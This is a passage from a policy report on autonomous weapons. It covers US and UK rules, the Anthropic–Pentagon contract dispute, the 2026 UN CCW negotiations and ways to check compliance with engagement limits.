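On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drones and other autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems with industry and the other services.

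The mission, as reported, concerns supply and adoption and does not change who may authorise a strike. The present directive requires combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons in line with the weapons' design, testing and approval, and this requirement would also apply to this commander.

The new combatant command could still affect how well the limits work. Vincent writes that creating it requires a new law, while the National Law Review says the president can create it under existing authority and notify Congress within 60 days, as happened with Space Command in 2019. The National Law Review cites the statute and is probably right about the command itself. Both agree that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

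The Senate's draft defence bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. An organisation that is supposed to field drones quickly has a reason to be lenient if it also judges whether they are ready. The Pentagon's independent test office exists to prevent that, but it has lost many of its staff. Support in Congress for the new command looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

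### The Senate's draft for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. It would put several of the directive's rules into law and add others. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it, covered systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
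- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.

The draft would also write the senior review into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

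The record-keeping rule would specify what logs must contain, which the directive leaves open. Records of near misses would be just as valuable because they could start to provide the missing figures on strikes that operators refused, provided that units report honestly and someone outside them can read the reports.

The supervision rule is less clear. On a strict reading, a weapon must allow supervision for as long as it can fire, so any weapon that attacks after losing its link would be illegal. On a loose reading, it only needs a control link that works in good conditions. Only the loose reading would let the US field the kind of long-range search weapon for which the argument from jamming is strongest. Drafters could settle this with one sentence specifying what the weapon must do when supervision fails, much as the 2012 directive did for lost communications.

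Moving the rules into law would make them harder to remove, because only Congress can repeal a statute, whereas the deputy secretary of defence can sign a new directive. The draft law would still rely on the Pentagon's test office to judge whether weapons work, and the Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

As of early December 2026, the bill was still before Congress. The committee's Republican majority had accepted the autonomy provisions, which came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. That improves the provisions' chances of surviving, but a committee draft is not binding, and the House and Senate still have to agree on one text.

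### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit by contract

A supplier might also try to limit what a weapon does. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supplied its tools to the Pentagon's classified networks. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans.

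The company's argument about weapons was mainly technical. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The argument has some merit, since a maker usually knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and the trials described earlier show how badly recognition can fail in new surroundings. But it would not justify a permanent ban, because the model might become reliable enough.

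Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considers lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The argument for this is that voters choose the government that commands the armed forces, but not the directors of an AI company, and that a force relying on a supplier's software can't let the supplier decide during a war which missions to support. The June memorandum expresses the same concern as the need for a supply chain that nobody can sever during a conflict.

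The two sides disagreed so sharply because limiting the model to lawful use rules out very little here. No US law forbids fully autonomous weapons, and the directive permits them after review. A promise of lawful use would therefore not have addressed Anthropic's concern about these weapons.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told the department to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). AP describes the label as meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Telling other companies to avoid a supplier goes much further than the ordinary purchasing decision not to buy from it when its terms are unacceptable.

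Anthropic sued, and the first rulings differed. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither was a final judgment. Both rulings concerned how far the government may go in acting against a supplier that says no, and neither gave a supplier the right to keep the contract on its own terms.

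The June memorandum made such limits harder to obtain. The White House instructed agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

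That reading goes a little beyond the text, which is mainly about a company's power to interfere. A buyer could agree in writing not to put a model in an autonomous weapon and still refuse to let the company turn the model off. But a company that learns the buyer has broken that agreement can do little except go to court or withdraw its service, and the memorandum is meant to prevent withdrawal.

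Even a supplier that got its terms would have trouble enforcing them, because it may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. The terms also depend on what "autonomous weapons" means, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that there is no agreement on this. The directive's definition covers a supervised gun that shoots down missiles, which Anthropic may not have had in mind. A contract can keep one company's product out of a weapon, which may matter a lot for a while if that product is the best available, but the Pentagon can still buy a model from someone else and build the weapon.

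### British policy

British policy, set out in the Ministry of Defence paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. Like the US directive, the policy allows advance approval and doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

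Ministers have also told Parliament that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. What this rules out depends on the meaning of "fully autonomous". British doctrine from 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which describes hardly any weapon in service. The US directive would class the Royal Navy's Phalanx as an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition, but the government declined in its 2024 reply. The United States says it may build autonomous weapons and the United Kingdom says it won't, but their policies are closer than this suggests because they define the term differently and require similar human involvement.

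In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence added internal rules on dependable AI, JSP 936. They make named senior officers answerable for the responsible use of AI in their parts of the organisation. Naming the officers in advance makes it easier to find out afterwards who made a decision. Ministers can change these rules, or the 2022 policy, without a vote in Parliament.

The United Kingdom has a firmer obligation than the United States to review new weapons, because it is a party to Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 of the protocol requires these reviews. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry them out, and the ministry doesn't normally publish the results.

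### Who enforces the rules

A limit on a weapon is worth more if somebody other than its user can enforce it. Few of these rules meet that test.

| Rule | Who enforces it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Senior reviewers and the chain of command | They can refuse approval, withdraw the weapon or discipline staff. The directive sets no penalties of its own |
| Notices and reports to Congress | The defence committees | Hearings, public criticism or less money |
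| US targeting doctrine | Commanders | Whatever their superiors decide |
| June 2026 memorandum | The president and heads of agencies | Suppliers can lose contracts. A missed deadline has no stated penalty |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Nobody until it becomes law, then mainly the Pentagon and Congress | Nothing yet |
| A supplier's terms of use | The supplier, if it finds out | A lawsuit or withdrawal, at the risk of losing the business |
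| UK policy and JSP 936 | Ministers and the Ministry of Defence | Internal action and questions in Parliament |
| Article 36 review in the UK | The ministry's own lawyers | The state breaks a treaty, but no outside body checks each review |

The White House memorandum states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government. People whose relatives died in a strike could not use it to sue on the grounds that the weapon was not controllable enough.

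Besides the directive, the Pentagon has a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which has even less force. The official who led the GAO's review told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that it was a memo and not a department instruction. Officials on four of the ten projects reviewed said that their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, on clearer oversight duties and on staffing, but had not carried them out by 22 October. In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Staff who hear that from the secretary are unlikely to delay a project because it conflicts with the tenets.

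Criminal law carries the heaviest penalties. American and British courts can try their own soldiers for war crimes, and the United Kingdom, unlike the United States, also accepts the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. But a war crime generally requires intent, or at least recklessness. A commander who deliberately sends a weapon against a school can go to prison, but one who activates an approved weapon within its approved limits has probably committed no crime if it mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. The same is true in most cases of officials who accepted too few tests of the weapon.

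## The text negotiated at the United Nations

The American and British rules bind only the governments that wrote them, and each government can rewrite its own. An international agreement would be harder to drop. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. (Some news stories give 5 September because the chair stopped the clock and the talks ran past midnight.) The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which states could later turn into rules. The text is non-binding (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

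### From the December draft to the adopted report

All four engagement limits appeared in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Under this draft, states "should" ensure human judgement and control through several measures:

- restricting the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
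- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during use
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

None of these measures was mandatory. The draft used "prohibited" and "must" for other provisions, but it used "should" for these and listed them as examples of how to exercise control. A state that preferred other means could have argued that it was still following the text.

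Three more drafts followed before the final report, according to the document list from UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result for states the following week. The table compares the December draft with the adopted text, as described in his summary and by others who took part in or followed the talks.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report of September 2026 |
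|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed for compliance with international law | Kept |
| Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | States should restrict them | Not mentioned in the chair's summary |
| Weapon changing its own mission parameters | States should prevent significant changes | Absent, according to France |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | States should ensure it | Not mentioned in the chair's summary |
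| Review of modified weapons | States should carry it out | Absent, according to France |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |

The chair's summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The summary mentions requirements for control and human judgement, with "relevant measures", and for people to be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This is too general to establish whether the four limits survived, so the December draft alone is not enough to cite them as agreed. Panama regretted that the adopted report lacked some guidance on applying judgement and control in practice, but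 did not specify what was missing.

There is better evidence about mission parameters. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still commenting on paragraph 36D, which dealt with them, according to a United Nations transcript. A week later, France listed limits on a system changing its own parameters among the missing elements. Negotiators seem to have removed the provision in the last hours. The loss is serious because the parameters contain the weapon's other limits. A commander can confine a weapon to 20 square kilometres, but this does little if the software may enlarge the area by itself.

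Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other losses. The final version drops references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It covers only IHL, not all international law. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and so has reason to emphasise what was lost, but Austria, which joined the consensus, also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

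The chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because of a disagreement over one verb, and left the matter for possible future negotiations. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, but that replacing it with "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have.

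#### What a number would have added

Unlike limits on target types, area and time, a cap on the number of engagements would have set a maximum even if recognition proved much worse in the field than in tests.

The December draft referred to the number of engagements that weapons can undertake "autonomously", so a person could presumably have authorised more once the weapons reached that number. It didn't specify whether the number applied to each weapon or to the whole force, though the reference to the "scale of the operation" suggests the whole force.

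The limit on the number of strikes would have changed little for single-use drones, because a commander who launches 30 of them has already limited the operation to 30 strikes. For a gun, or a vehicle carrying dozens of missiles, it would have been the only fixed limit lower than the ammunition supply.

### What a system "is capable of"

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report contains a working definition. It covers any combination of weaponry and other technology "operating together" that "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with fatal results, without an operator intervening.

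Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood this wording: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing". The definition does not depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function, and the group did not adopt states' proposals for definitions of that kind. A drone with a dormant autonomous mode therefore has the relevant capability even if its maker sells it as remotely piloted. The US directive also defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do.

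The reference to loss of life was more contentious. On 1 September, according to another United Nations transcript, Israel and Greece supported adding "with lethal force". Belgium worried that this would exclude cyber weapons and less-lethal weapons, and Denmark pointed out that the IHL rules on weapons do not depend on lethality. Switzerland and Ireland suggested writing just "force". The adopted wording keeps the reference to lethality, but the chair recorded that "is capable of" also covers the manner of engagement. A munition that could kill is therefore included even when it is used to destroy an unstaffed radar, while a device that can only jam radios seems to be excluded.

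The words "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated" from the December draft. The chair said the meaning was the same. Aurel Sari disputes this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they might still count as operating together. In a network where one sensor finds a target, a separate computer checks it and a distant launcher fires, the parts that make up "the weapon" may change from one strike to the next.

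Sari concludes that equipment which is not itself a weapon might need a legal review under Article 36 because it may contribute to an autonomous strike. Reviewing every weather station on this basis would be a heavy burden. But a review makes sense for a computer that picks a target and passes it straight to a launcher with no person in between, because reviewing only the launcher would miss the part that chooses the target.

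The ICRC had called the definition in the July draft "workable and principled" and warned against weakening it or reducing its scope. The adopted definition is broad if judged by capability alone, but it is provisional, and an exception can exclude a weapon that would otherwise meet it.

### A group that people chose, or a class to choose from

The exception applies when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". Its breadth depends on what counts as a specific group. If "all enemy tanks in the province" counted, most autonomous weapons would fall outside the definition.

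The chair's recorded understanding rules this out. A specific group is one that people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the weapon only a category or class of objects, and the weapon determines which of them to engage, the definition applies. The US directive draws almost the same line between a discrete group of targets and a model of tank.

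| Instruction | Who chooses the object | Does the definition apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the convoy on that road | People | No |
| Attack any tank in this valley | The weapon | Yes |
| Attack these three fighters, wherever each of them is | People choose, the weapon searches | Unclear |

Norway discussed a case like the last one on 1 September. It argued that three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a group, even if the operator has singled out each of them, so a weapon sent after all three would be covered. Under the chair's later explanation, only who determined the grouping matters, so such a weapon might not be covered. The difference could matter a great deal for a drone that carries photographs of 50 wanted people, because software would decide whether a face on camera matches one of them, even if people had chosen every name.

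The exception also makes the definition depend on how a weapon is used as well as what it can do. A Phalanx always has the ability to fire by itself, but in manual mode an operator determines each target, so the exception seems to cover those engagements. In automatic mode, the same gun would meet the definition.

#### Whether a choice of target is enough

Brazil did not want the exception to apply merely because someone had picked a target, and the chair suggested requiring people to determine "the moment of engagement" as well. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement", and the United States preferred "timing of attack".

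Israel objected to the added condition, arguing that once people have determined the specific target, they have made the critical judgement, and the exact moment of the strike is secondary. Singapore objected that a state can determine only the expected circumstances of an attack, because the weather may change and the enemy may move. It proposed that people should "take into account the anticipated circumstances", and South Korea agreed.

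China pointed out that forces have used weapons triggered by their victims since the First World War, and that nobody laying one knows when it will go off. It argued that requiring users to know this would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Belgium feared that the requirement would instead exclude autonomous weapons. China seems to be right that the requirement would widen the definition, because an extra condition makes an exception harder to meet.

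Israel's argument is convincing when the strike follows quickly. After an hour, though, the original choice of target is a poor guide to who is standing next to it. Singapore's wording would at least make planners consider that delay beforehand. In the understanding recorded on 4 September, the chair mentioned only who had determined the targets, not the moment or the circumstances.

### Control of the weapon or of its effects

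There is a similar disagreement in the provisions on human control, over whether control must be continuous or whether it is enough to control the weapon's effects. If control had to be continuous, someone would need to be able to intervene throughout the mission, and a weapon that lost its link would have to stop. If controlling the effects is enough, people can exercise much of that control beforehand by choosing the area, the time and the targets.

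On 4 September, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that they create no legal standard beyond existing IHL. Turkey also understood the paragraph on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had previously authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection might include shooting at whatever threatens the weapon, so a drone sent to destroy one radar could fire at an air-defence crew that nobody had selected.

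Russia, the United States, Italy and Austria all joined the consensus on the adopted text, but they interpret it differently. Russia says that human control is important for compliance with the law, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. The United States sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement, Reuters reports. Italy reads the text as allowing people to exercise control directly or indirectly. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of these weapons.

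The ICRC's proposals point to a workable middle position. This position would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would restrict the rest, requiring supervision only as far as feasible. People would then have to control a weapon's effects on its surroundings even when they can't control the weapon itself. The December draft similarly prohibited using weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires.

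This approach allows advance authorisation but makes its validity depend on how narrow the limits are. Turkey's reading contains no such condition, so permission to attack any truck in a province for a week would satisfy it, because a person has authorised those parameters.

Even narrow limits may not settle the legal question if the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* is right that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the sensor has found a launcher and not an ice-cream van. As evidence, the article cites draft rules that the ICRC wrote in 1958, which required both that a target belong to a recognised military category and that the attacker identify it.

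The argument is persuasive but limited. The duty is to do what is feasible, and it is unsettled whether a person can meet it by choosing a sufficiently reliable recogniser and a place with no ice-cream vans. If so, the tests of the recogniser become part of the legal case for each strike. According to France, the adopted report leaves the technical requirements for testing to later discussion.

Turkey also insisted that "must" in the text reflected only obligations that each state already had. Its list of examples did not include paragraph 36, on control measures, which is consistent with the "should" in the December draft. But the list was not exhaustive, so the omission does not prove how the final paragraph is worded.

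### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

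Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that states settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed the group to work towards binding law, but under the agreed wording, two years of work could end in another voluntary text.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

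Other counts differ because they measure different things. Forty-two countries supported a statement Brazil delivered in September 2025 declaring the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. The ICRC also refers to an October 2026 resolution of a UN General Assembly committee in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument. An instrument can be non-binding, so those states did not necessarily call for a treaty.

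The 70 parties make up 55% of the membership, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

#### Reasons for and against binding rules

Supporters want common rules before national ones diverge. Austria told the September preparatory meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine international law, and that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining questions. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Panama doubted that repeating ten years of discussion was worth the cost, and suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if its mandate was similar. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the UN human rights office's warning that, without a ban, weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and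 criminals.

Russia answers that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It sees no convincing case for additional preventive restrictions, and thinks such weapons could reduce the harm of war. Turkey does not want the group's work to be a step towards a binding instrument. India worries about impeding legitimate research and stigmatising new technology, and notes that states face different security conditions.

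The United States favours national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Reuters. At the preparatory meeting it asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions, specialised subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. These requests are sensible for a technical subject, but they would also postpone a decision, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the aim is careful work or delay.

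Several states fall between these camps. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding and political commitments. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations but offered to work on any version that could win consensus. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. The United Kingdom also emphasised broad support and, in its statement to that meeting, took no position on whether the result should bind states.

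As Russia says, existing law covers autonomous weapons, but it sets no maximum area, duration or number of engagements, and states disagree about which limits follow from its general principles. This supports more specific rules, binding or not. Making them binding adds the most when a government is tempted to break them, but for the same reason it makes governments that build these weapons less willing to sign.

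Supporters could take the subject to another forum, as states did when they agreed the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those bans. South Africa and South Korea both warned against dividing the work between forums. South Africa did so even though it wants binding negotiations, because a treaty without the main military powers would leave out many of the weapons it was meant to control. A text weak enough for every power to accept would cover more of those weapons but do less to restrict them.

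Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the November outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate supports both descriptions, since states have agreed for the first time to develop an instrument but have not promised to make it binding.

### Checking compliance from outside

Even with a binding protocol, other states would still have to find out whether a force obeyed it. An engagement limit is usually a few numbers in a computer's memory, which someone watching a drone can't see, and a remotely piloted drone may look identical to an autonomous one. A News notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

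Outsiders can often see the results of a strike.

| Limit | What outsiders may find out | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | What the weapon hit | The permitted types, and whether the hit was a mistake |
| Area | Where it hit | The boundary |
| Time | When it hit | When the permission began and ended |
| Number | How many impacts there were | The cap, and how many weapons shared it |

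Wreckage can also help reveal an autonomous mode, as it did after the Zaporizhzhia strike, where the drone had no control antenna and its list of object types was unencrypted. A state that wanted to hide such a mode could encrypt the list and fit an antenna.

#### Sealed records

In an ICRAC working paper, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested keeping tamper-proof records of each engagement, which a treaty organisation could later ask to see. Ordinary cryptography can keep such a record secret without letting its owner rewrite it. After a strike, the force calculates a short code from the complete log and sends the organisation only the code, which doesn't reveal what is in the log. If someone later complains about the strike, the force hands over the log and inspectors calculate the code again. If even one digit of the log has been changed, the two codes won't match.

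Gubrud and Altmann wanted a way to confirm that a person had directly controlled the attack. If an attack were instead authorised in advance, the sealed record would also have to contain the permitted targets, area, time and number, and the force would have to submit the record's code before launch. Otherwise a commander could define the permitted area after the strike to include the place it hit. A force could avoid revealing when attacks were about to begin by submitting a fixed number of codes every day, some of them for empty files.

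Inspectors could open a random sample of records instead of every one. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes in a year, 10 of them outside the permitted limits. Inspectors who open 100 records have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those 10, and with 300 records the chance is about 97%. That might be enough to deter a government from making violations routine.

This calculation assumes that the force records the ten strikes truthfully. If it never submits a code for them, no sample will find them, though inspectors could compare the number of records with known impacts or with the ammunition used. A false log written before its code is submitted would also pass, because the code proves only that nobody has changed the file since. Signatures from separately held keys and raw sensor data make forgery harder, but a government could still manage it, because it controls its own operators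 and equipment. If a weapon attacks without a communications link, its last minutes may never reach the record.

Sealed records therefore seem most useful to a government that wants to prove it followed the rules or investigate its own forces. They are much less useful against a government that planned to cheat from the start.

#### Inspections

Inspectors could visit a base and test whether a weapon fires outside its limits, but technicians could install different software after the visit. A fingerprint of the installed program would help here too, since inspectors could return and check, without reading the program, that it hadn't changed. However, the weapon's own computer would have to report the fingerprint accurately, and every legitimate update would produce a new one. Keeping the limits in a small separate chip, as some interlock designs do, would make these checks easier because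 the chip would need fewer updates than the classifier.

States show little interest in going that far. Turkey declared that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. The December draft left each state to investigate incidents through its own mechanisms, and encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews. The CCW's mines protocol likewise has no inspectors and depends on national reports and domestic enforcement. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed could build some confidence between governments that already trust each other, but they would not expose a hidden mode.

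Drafters could avoid part of the problem by limiting hardware, as states did when they exempted some cluster munitions based on the number and weight of their submunitions. An inspector can see that a drone carries one warhead, which limits it to one strike, and can measure its battery or fuel tank, which limits how long it can fly. Such limits are hard to change unnoticed, but they are crude. A drone with an hour's fuel at 100 km/h can reach any town within 100 kilometres, and only its software prevents it from entering one.
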